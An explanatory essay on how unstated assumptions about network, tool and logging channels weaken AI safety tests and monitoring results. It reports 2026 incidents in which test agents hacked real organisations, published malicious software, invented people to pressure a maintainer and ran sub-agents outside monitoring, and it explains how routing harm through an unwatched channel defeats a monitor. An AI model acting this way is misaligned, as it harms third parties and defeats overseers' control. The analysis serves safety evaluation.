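# Unstated assumptions about the channels open to an AI model in safety tests and monitoring

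## What a safety test assumes about what a model can do

Companies, government institutes and independent research groups test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text and computer code. The result of a test depends on the setting built for it. For example, a model with a web browser can do things that the same model cannot do without one. Every result therefore rests on an assumption about the model's channels, the routes by which information or effects can pass into or out of the test. A channel might be a network connection, the output of a tool, a file that an earlier test left on a disk, or a meaning hidden in ordinary-looking text. Evaluators can make this assumption without writing it down or checking it. If it is wrong, the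 test may still finish and produce a plausible result that readers will misinterpret.

### A coding agent in an offline test

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which writes an answer and stops, a coding agent opens a file, changes it, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, with little or no human oversight.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, sketches a task in which an agent must fix a program that lets someone log in with an empty password. Automatic tests then check that the fixed program rejects empty passwords. Suppose, going beyond the guide, that the program is public and its maintainers published a fix months ago. The evaluators want to know whether the agent can work out the fix itself, so they run the test offline. Because a model's output varies between attempts, or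 runs, they do many runs.

The model only produces text. The harness is the software between the model and the computer. It gives the model its task and a list of tools, carries out each request the model writes, returns the output and records the exchange. In this test, the model might have separate tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets a model act as an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, uses "harness" to mean the agent harness, the layer of planning, tool use and checking around a model. Under either usage, a score measures the model and its harness together, and a different set of tools could have produced a different score.

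The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives limits on internet access and on file permissions as typical restrictions. A sandbox protects the outside world, and it also determines what the test can show. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how to measure such environments, treats the sandbox as the conditions under which people can test a claim about a system, and says a reviewer should be able to find the exact point where the conclusion stops. For the coding agent, the conclusion covers only what it can do offline, and whether the machine really was offline is a separate question.

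The harness produces a transcript of the run, which records the agent's tool calls, their outputs and any reasoning the model wrote out. Anthropic's guide warns against confusing this record with the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The transcript may also omit some of what happened during the run, which matters more for what follows. If the coding agent starts a program of its own, the transcript contains the command that started it and whatever the program printed, but not necessarily anything else the program did.

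The last component is the monitor, a person or program that reviews an agent's activity for harmful or forbidden actions. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and internal workings as things a monitor can examine. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, places the monitor outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter the monitor's records. In the coding test, the monitor could be another language model that reads every transcript and flags any attempt to reach the network or tamper with the tests.

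### Scores and control results

If the agent's repair passes the tests in 60 of 100 runs, that figure is a capability score. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the score measures how often this agent did this job with these tools, on a machine that the evaluators took to be offline.

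A control result is a finding that safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. For the coding agent, the finding might be that the sandbox and the monitor would together keep any weakness the model tried to slip into the program from reaching users. Developers can use such a finding in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes two such arguments. Developers can argue that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm (an inability argument) or that their control measures prevent it from doing so (a control argument).

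The control argument requires more work from the people who make it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) says they have to assume that some of the AI systems will pursue their best strategy for causing harm. They must then list the strategies open to those systems, and a red team, a group that plays the attacker, must design test tasks to stand in for those strategies. If nobody knows about a channel, the strategies that use it will be left off the list and nobody will design tasks for them. A control result therefore depends much more on a complete list of channels than a capability score does, because it covers what an agent could have done by any route, while a capability score reports what the agent did.

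### Affordances, and what an agent can reach from them

Researchers often use the word "affordance" for the things that a model has to work with. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the London group Apollo Research (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), defines a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities in its environment for influencing the world, such as access to the internet. The term has since appeared in company documents. In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the threat as a model using "powerful affordances within an organization" to tamper with its systems or decisions. "Affordance" is a narrower term than "channel". An internet connection is both, but a forgotten file containing the answer is only a channel into the run, because nobody would think of it as a means of affecting the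 world.

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to separate three senses of "capable". Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any affordances. A chatbot in storage that nobody is running still has the absolute capability to chat. Contextual capabilities are the behaviours open to a system with the affordances it has now. A system may have learned to browse the web, but without an internet connection it is not contextually capable of browsing. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus everything the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. The paper's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with web access, find a calculator app and use it. Current models hardly need a calculator for this, but the distinction still applies.

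Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities. Its absolute capabilities stay the same, because they already cover every possible set of affordances. For the coding agent, downloading the published repair is plainly within its absolute capabilities. The evaluators believe it is outside the agent's contextual capabilities, since they have supplied no browser. Whether it is reachable depends on whether the agent could get a network connection through anything on the machine, which can't be determined from the list of tools alone.

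Reachable capabilities matter most in a test of agents because one affordance can turn into others. A tool for running commands can also be used to write new tools, and Lu points out that an agent which lacks something it needs could write the code for it on a second attempt within the same run. When ordinary software fails a test, a human developer changes it before the next round, whereas an agent can plan again, delegate part of the work or look elsewhere. The harness often specifies only the result and leaves the method open. In a harmless example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking in a customer-service test. It found a loophole in the airline's policy, failed the test as written, and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The designers had missed the loophole even though they wrote the rules, but it had nothing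 to do with network access, so it is only indirect evidence about channels.

What an agent can reach depends on its skill as well as its surroundings, so a stronger model may reach further than its predecessor did in the same sandbox. A list of channels that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be incomplete for a newer one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a version of this problem in July 2026, when agents that had deliberately been given internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

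### Where belief and fact come apart

The assumed set contains the channels that the evaluators believed were open, and the actual set contains those that were. In the coding test, the assumed set consists of the task description and tool outputs as inputs, and the edits and transcript as outputs. The actual set contains every channel that the machine, the network and the harness permit. Three kinds of mismatch between the sets account for the cases that matter here.

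A channel may be open during a test when the evaluators believe it is closed. Suppose the coding agent's machine has an internet connection after all. The agent finds the maintainers' fix, copies it, and passes. Its score goes up, but part of that score now measures the ability to look up an answer, which the evaluators meant to exclude. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases that arose from this kind of mismatch. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew.

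A channel may also be missing from the test but present in deployment, when people put the system to real use. Here the evaluators did cut the connection, so their score is a sound measurement of an offline agent. But if a company then gives its programmers the same agent with web search, a memory of earlier sessions and access to internal documents, a low offline score is poor evidence about what that agent can do. Information alone can make the difference, and Sharkey and colleagues note that a model with no ability in offensive hacking may show some once its instructions include the documentation for hacking software. They recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances. Evaluators could also underestimate the agent if a tool they supplied silently failed throughout the test.

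The second mismatch is hard to rule out when nobody has described the system that the result is about. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell what tools and accumulated context the model would have in deployment. Their contact with DeepMind was limited, so the company may have had a fuller description internally, but a reader of the published case cannot compare the channels in the tests with those in deployment.

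The remaining mismatch concerns activity that evaluators wrongly believe is monitored. They may correctly identify every channel open to the model. For example, they may know that a coding agent can hand part of its work to a second agent, and allow this, without noticing that the harness records only the first agent's steps. When the monitor flags nothing in the transcripts, they take this as a sign of good conduct, though it may only reflect missing records. According to an account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the blog rud.is (2026), sub-agents ran outside the company's monitoring, and staff learned of them only because one had deleted a large number of jobs.

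### What makes an assumption unstated

Most assumptions behind a test do no harm. The ones that cause trouble are those that nobody has stated or checked in a way that could show them to be wrong. Some don't appear in any report, prompt or check. The write-up of the coding test might record that the runs were offline but not whether anyone cleared the disk between runs, because the question never came up. Anthropic's guide describes a small example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the grading tests checked only one location, an agent could write the script correctly and still fail.

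Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask developers to describe the system and its surroundings as they "explicitly or implicitly assumed" them to be while building their case. Developers can do this more easily if their argument has a place for assumptions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) has a separate section of assumptions for each of its main types of argument, including inability and control. Such a section may still be incomplete, but outsiders know where to look for omissions.

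Other assumptions are written down but untested. They are unstated in the sense that nobody has identified them as assumptions, because they read like descriptions of the set-up. The sentence "you have no internet access" in an agent's instructions does not close a connection, yet someone who later reads the transcript will naturally take it as a fact about the machine. In the Anthropic incidents, the instructions contained such a statement, and the company later concluded that carefully validating every internet access path beforehand would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Lu describes such a check for a network block, in which the tester attempts a connection and then looks in an independently collected record of network traffic to see whether the block stopped it.

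A search for errors caused by an untested belief can also depend on that same belief. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 past transcripts from runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, using an AI agent for the search. A later alignment assessment by Anthropic (2026) reports that the search missed other transcripts from runs with internet access, and that these included a fourth incident.

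## How a wrong assumption changes what a result means

Suppose the evaluators run the coding agent 1,000 times, have a monitor read every transcript, and find no attempt to slip a weakness into the program. It would be tempting to report that the agent is safe. Their evidence supports a narrower, conditional claim: for behaviour that uses only the assumed set of channels, the chance of undetected harm in a run is at most some small value, ε. In the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

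P(undetected harm | the run uses only the assumed set) ≤ ε

Anyone who wants to use the agent needs to know the overall chance of undetected harm, which also depends on w, the share of runs in which the agent goes outside the assumed set. The evaluators have no limit for those runs, so in the worst case all of them end in undetected harm. The overall limit is then ε(1 − w) + w, where ε is the limit for runs inside the set. If ε is 0.3% and w is 2%, the overall limit is about 2.3%, of which 2 percentage points come from behaviour that nobody tested.

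Ten times as many runs might cut ε to 0.03%, but the overall limit would only fall to about 2.0%. The extra runs don't help much because they repeat the same test conditions. If the test machine has no internet connection, even 10,000 runs contain no examples of online behaviour. If the machine has a connection that nobody knows about, some runs may well use it, but the evaluators will count them as offline runs. An odd line in a transcript might reveal the connection, but a count of harmful outcomes won't, because it contains no information about which channels were open.

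### A precedent from Wi-Fi security

Mathematical proofs have the same weakness, even though a proof covers every case in its model and a test covers only a sample. The WPA2 standard protected modern Wi-Fi networks in 2017. In its handshake, a device and an access point exchange messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, five researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs covered the encryption itself, but they assumed a condition, and nobody had shown that the handshake met it. In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack, which worked against correct implementations of the standard.

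The 2005 proof was still valid, and the key was still secret. But the proof's model left out the step in which a device installs the key, and that step failed. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that researchers had closely studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two connected. He attributed this to the difficulty of the analysis, since the number of cases grows exponentially as parts are added.

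Vanhoef found the problem while rereading code for a different paper. Checking the old proof line by line would not have exposed it. Later, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model that included enough of the real system to detect the attack, and with it the first formal argument that the repaired standard meets its security guarantees.

Omissions are harder to find in a test of an AI agent than in a proof, where the formal model is written out and an outsider can look for the missing step. The test comes with a machine, a harness and often a short description of both, so the outsider has to work out which channels the evaluators assumed were open to the agent before looking for any they left out.

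### A monitor with a gap

A monitoring result can be worked through in numbers. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions on the channels it watches. (That figure has several parts of its own, which a later section takes up.) Now let a share q of the agent's harmful actions go through a channel that the monitor does not watch. It catches none of those, and 95% of the rest, so overall detection is:

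0.95 × (1 − q)

When a share q of harmful actions goes through a channel the monitor doesn't cover, detection drops. At q = 0.1 the monitor catches 85.5% of harmful actions, and the share it misses almost triples, from 5% to 14.5%. Detection falls to 47.5% at q = 0.5 and to zero at q = 1. Improving the monitor does little to make up for the uncovered channel. At q = 0.1, a perfect monitor would catch 90% of harmful actions, while the original monitor would catch 95% if it covered that channel too.

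The test that produced the 95% doesn't show any of this. The people who design the test cases send harmful actions only through the channels they know about, so q is always zero in the test.

The value of q in deployment depends on the agent. One kind of agent finds the gap by accident. Some of its ordinary work passes through the unwatched channel, and it occasionally does something harmful there. For this agent, q is roughly the share of its harmful actions that occur in the channel because its tasks happen to lead there, and it should stay fairly stable until the tasks, the tools or the model change. If evaluators later discover the channel, they can estimate q from whatever traces remain and correct the old figure.

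An agent that wants to avoid detection, however, can send every harmful action through the unwatched channel if it knows which one that is. Then q is 1 and detection is zero, while the monitor still scores 95% on the channels it watches. q will be lower if the agent doesn't know where the gap is or can't do the harm it intends through that channel alone. But a control result has to hold against the model's best strategy, so evaluators should take q as 1 for any gap they can't rule out, unless they have evidence that the model could not find it or use it.

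Channels deserve more attention than the other conditions attached to a measurement because an agent has some influence over which channels it uses. Every measurement relies on unstated assumptions, but they usually don't matter because the thing being measured can't affect whether they hold.

### What zero observed events can show

Safety tests and monitoring often record no escapes, sabotage or flags. Medicine has dealt with such results for decades, because a drug trial may end without a single case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) gives the standard tool for interpreting them, the rule of three. If no events occur among n participants, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n. After 300 participants with no cases, the side effect might still occur in 1 person in 100, but is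 unlikely to be more common.

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no events in n runs, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if an event has probability p in each run. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. For 1,000 runs, that is 0.3%. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

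When a study reports zero events, Loke and colleagues ask how many patients the investigators studied and for how long, and how thorough their methods for detecting harm were. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, so using it assumes that the investigators would have noticed any event that occurred.

If a detector finds only a share r of cases, the chance that a run produces a detected case is rp instead of p. Putting rp into the same calculation gives an upper limit on p of about 3/(nr). With 1,000 runs and r = 0.6, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. People who survey populations for disease routinely make this adjustment. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* also allows for false alarms. It reduces to rp when there are none, for example because someone checks every flag by hand.

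A value of r well below 1 is realistic. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that judge the work of agents, reports recall from about 33% to 91%, depending on the model, the set-up and the type of task. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a judge finds. At 33%, the limit after 1,000 clean runs would be 0.9%. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had two models look for faulty tasks in a customer-service test. Recall was higher there, at 92% and 96% measured against the researchers' own manual check, though both models also flagged many sound tasks. Neither study asked its judges to find sabotage, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that r has to be measured for each purpose.

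An unwatched channel lowers r as well. For the monitor above, r is 0.95(1 − q), and the two formulas combine as follows.

| Share of harmful actions through the unwatched channel (q) | Overall detection | Upper limit after 1,000 runs with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.32% |
| 0.1 | 85.5% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 0.63% |
| 1 | 0% | none |

The limit barely changes while q is small, so a modest gap only slightly weakens a zero result if the agent finds the gap only by chance. The bottom row has no limit, and even a million clean runs would not produce one.

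The rule of three also assumes that the n runs are independent. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, shows that animals from the same herd provide less information than the same number of independent animals, and this can also be true of runs that share stored data. Developers also count different things as n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with thirty attempts at each, and Google's counted a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These counts are not interchangeable as n in the rule of three, and the rule can't be applied to a "0%" reported without a denominator.

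### Which results a mismatch flatters

Measurement researchers distinguish two ways a result can mislead, and Kirgis and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the capability it is meant to measure. It has external validity if that capability carries over to the setting where people will use the agent. Which kind of validity a flaw threatens depends on the claim being made. If a test stops an agent early to save money, that threatens internal validity when the claim is about what the agent can do in general, and external validity when the claim is about what it can do on that budget.

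A test loses internal validity when a channel that evaluators believe is closed is actually open. The result usually overstates the model's capability, as when the coding agent downloads the published fix, but extra access can also hurt performance. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model 401 questions from two tests of safety and bias, with and without web search. When they used the model through its API, web search lowered its accuracy on one of the tests from 88.5% to 80.6%.

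If developers argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a score inflated by an unknown channel makes their case look worse than it is. But if they argue that the sandbox contains the model, the unknown channel makes their case look better than it is, because they assume the sandbox closed a channel that was open.

Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that finding an answer online is a useful skill by arguing that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, not only to record whether it succeeded once. The objection has some force for the coding agent if programmers will use it with web access, since its accidental online score may then be a better guide than a true offline one. But the online score is still a poor guide to how the agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which are presumably the ones programmers care about.

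When a test omits a channel that is present in deployment, its results have less external validity. The score will usually understate what the deployed agent can do, making it look safer than it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine an extreme case, in which researchers ask a bare language model what it would do in a situation and treat the answers as evidence about agents built on that model. Compared with the bare model, an agent receives different inputs, can take many more actions, gets feedback over many steps, and has memory and prompts that change how it reasons.

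The evidence they cite includes an experiment with o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on machine-learning tasks. Better software around the model raised the share of its solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. They also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and the general question open. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a safety result for a model without tools also holds for an agent with them.

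Evaluators also can't correct for a missing channel by adjusting every score by the same amount. In an experiment by Encarnación and colleagues, the programming interface was more accurate than the ChatGPT website on one test when search was off, by 88.5% to 85.9%. With search on, the website was more accurate, by 84.4% to 80.6%. A buyer who compared the two with search off would have picked the less accurate one for use with search on.

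Evaluators also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a tool they supplied works when it does not. Kirgis and colleagues mention a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised an agent's performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The original score understated the agent's capability within the test itself, which is a failure of internal validity. Anyone relying on that score would have judged the agent less dangerous than it was.

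When evaluators wrongly believe that some activity is monitored, most capability scores are unaffected, because the grader checks the final state of the program, not the monitor's report. If evaluators remove the runs where they saw cheating, however, unseen cheating stays in and inflates the score. The mistake mainly damages the internal validity of the monitoring result, and it nearly always makes the agent look safer than it is, because evaluators usually treat an unrecorded action as one that did not happen. Missing records could in principle make an agent look worse, for instance by hiding that it had asked for permission.

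### Why the error is silent

A wrong assumption about channels produces no error message, because the harness, the grader and the monitor all work as designed. The coding agent's pass rate of 60 in 100 runs looks the same whether it worked out every repair or downloaded half of them. Likewise, a rate of zero flags looks the same whether the monitor covered every channel or missed one. An absurd score might prompt someone to investigate, but a rise from 60 to 68 when a new model comes out looks like the progress people expected.

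The customer-service test that Kirgis and colleagues studied shows how large an unnoticed error can be. Agents handled airline bookings by talking to a simulated customer and using a database. The researchers found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, including eight with faults in the database or the grading. When they excluded those tasks, the share solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Most of the faults had nothing to do with channels, so the case is weak evidence of how common channel errors are. But the lower figure had looked like an ordinary score for a hard test, and the researchers had to read the transcripts closely to find that it wasn't.

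A second source of evidence can reveal failures that the first one misses. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades every run twice. The task's own grader judges from the end state whether the agent succeeded, and another program then searches the databases, the log of calls to outside software and the agent's messages for signs of failure. Some runs pass the first check and fail the second. However, the second check can only find what those records contain, and a channel that nobody knew about may have left no entry in any of them.

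When a drug trial report does not mention side effects, Loke and colleagues advise that it is usually safest to assume that the investigators did not look for them or did not record them, and to count the missing figure as zero only in exceptional cases. The same default would suit a test report that does not mention how anyone checked the network.

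## Network access that evaluators believed was closed or harmless

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had used the internet to act against people and companies outside the test. Anthropic had believed its test machines were offline, while AISI had given its machines internet access on purpose and misjudged what the agents would do with it.

Both were testing hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from a machine on a simulated network. Because the task is to break in, the evaluators switch off safeguards that would stop a released model from trying. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, provided it can't reach anything real. A wrong belief about the network can therefore do more damage here than in the offline coding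 test, where the most likely result is an inflated score.

### A connection that nobody knew about

An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, as Anthropic reported on 30 July.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside contractor and two staff members of the independent evaluation group METR later examined the incident in the group's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents. It stopped all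 its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then recognised that the organisation was real and stopped.

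The earliest of these runs was in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents, which might have stayed unknown without the search. Irregular was still running its own investigation at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The open connection's effect on the capability scores is harder to determine. The connection could have raised them if Claude looked up things that the evaluators meant it to work out. In the incident runs, it may well have lowered them, because the models spent hours on outside systems that did not contain the flag. Anthropic's reports on the incidents cover the models' conduct and do not recalculate scores, so a reader can't tell which effect was larger.

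### A search that started from the same belief

Anthropic's July search covered only the 141,006 runs that it believed might have had internet access, and it missed a fourth incident. Anthropic explained in September that staff had found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026, so the problem was at least three months older than the July report had indicated.

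Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves, such as public network addresses, so staff no longer had to know in advance which runs were connected. In the second stage, Claude reviewed about 9.2 million of the transcripts, or 2%. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

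This is much better evidence than the July search provided, but the first stage can only detect a connection that left a trace in the transcript. The second stage depends on how reliably Claude recognises an incident, and four rediscoveries are a small test of that. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The rediscoveries are even weaker evidence if the people who designed the search had the four known cases in mind.

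Environments other than Irregular's were also misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that a review of the company's recent internal evaluations found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic also concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

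Other evaluators have begun similar searches. METR (2026) said in a security update the same day that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, and promised more detail. Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat any initial scan as provisional until it is clear how the searchers chose the transcripts.

### A connection that AISI had opened on purpose

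UK AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests hacking skill. It ran seven models on them, 122 runs in total, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download the tools they needed. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

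In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, which undermines the assumption that the runs were separate.

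On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The Anthropic incidents took far longer to detect, going unnoticed for months. But AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

Anthropic's assumed set of channels differed from the actual set, while AISI's matched it, at least for the network. Testing the connection would have exposed Anthropic's error, but at AISI it would only have confirmed what everyone already believed. AISI had thought of the connection as a way to bring in tools, but an ordinary internet connection also lets an agent send messages, open accounts and publish things. An entry reading "internet access: yes" would have been accurate but would not have warned anyone about these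 uses. A useful list of channels has to include what an agent could do through each one, and someone has to update those descriptions when a more capable model arrives.

The two organisations' rates of misconduct cannot be compared without knowing how many of Anthropic's runs were connected, and neither its July nor its September report gives that number. Anthropic found misconduct in six of 141,006 runs, about 0.004%, but that total covers many different tasks and models and consists of runs that might have had a connection. Every AISI run had one, and ten of the 122 (8%) involved misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, a rate of 21%. Five other models in AISI's test showed no misconduct, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to say much about any of them.

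### When the intended route was closed

Both organisations also made the reverse mistake of believing something was available to the agent when it wasn't. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but it doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

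At Anthropic, the research model's target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, which happened in the middle of the run. The model started looking elsewhere only after the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible, and tried to end the run. The command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to end the run seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

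An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the lack of a way to end the task mattered. Researchers added an instruction to the research model's transcript saying that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made success impossible. They restarted the model from around the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and it gave up within four turns every time. Evaluators who check only whether an agent has too many channels would miss this problem, because the fault was that a harmless channel did not work.

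### What the false statement hid

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. Much of the evidence came from the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation.

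The false statement in the prompt made it hard to tell a reckless model from a careful one, so Anthropic lost most of what it could have learned about the models from their behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless model would attack in 90% of runs whatever the prompt said. A careful model that believed the prompt might attack in 80%, because it would think the targets weren't real. An attack would then favour the reckless explanation by only 9 to 8. If the prompt had truthfully said that the internet was live, the careful model might attack in only 5% of runs, and an attack would favour the reckless explanation by 18 to 1.

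In its September assessment, Anthropic tried to recover some of this information and reached a harsher verdict. It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they tended to read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, or willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

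Some of the evidence for bias is weaker than it looks. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. But the copies saw each output without the earlier context, including the prompt saying that everything was simulated. It is reasonable to interpret an ambiguous output differently after reading that prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to bias.

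Experiments that changed the evidence are more convincing. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. If an honest mistake had been driving the behaviour, correcting it should have had more effect. The model's beliefs still had some effect. When the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

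The research model's case also looks worse than it did in July, when Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. When the run was replayed from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

### Permission mattered more than realism

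Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the July explanation, because it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they pressed it on who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript in four versions and recording how often the model engaged the real company's site.

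| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned, or tried to get past access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Added sign that the company was real | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Added notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Added prohibition from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unrounded percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, which would make the difference between 69% and 67% a single replay. The model already accepted that the company was real, and more proof of this made no visible difference, but telling the model that it had no permission made a large difference. Even in the unmodified version, most of the engagement consisted of reading, so 69% is not the rate of destructive attacks.

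The zero in the bottom row is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three for 48 replays, and replays that share one transcript are not really independent. The timing of a prohibition also seems to matter. In a similar experiment with Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The same pattern appeared in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts. An instruction at the start of a run that lasts ten hours or more may therefore be much less effective than these replays suggest.

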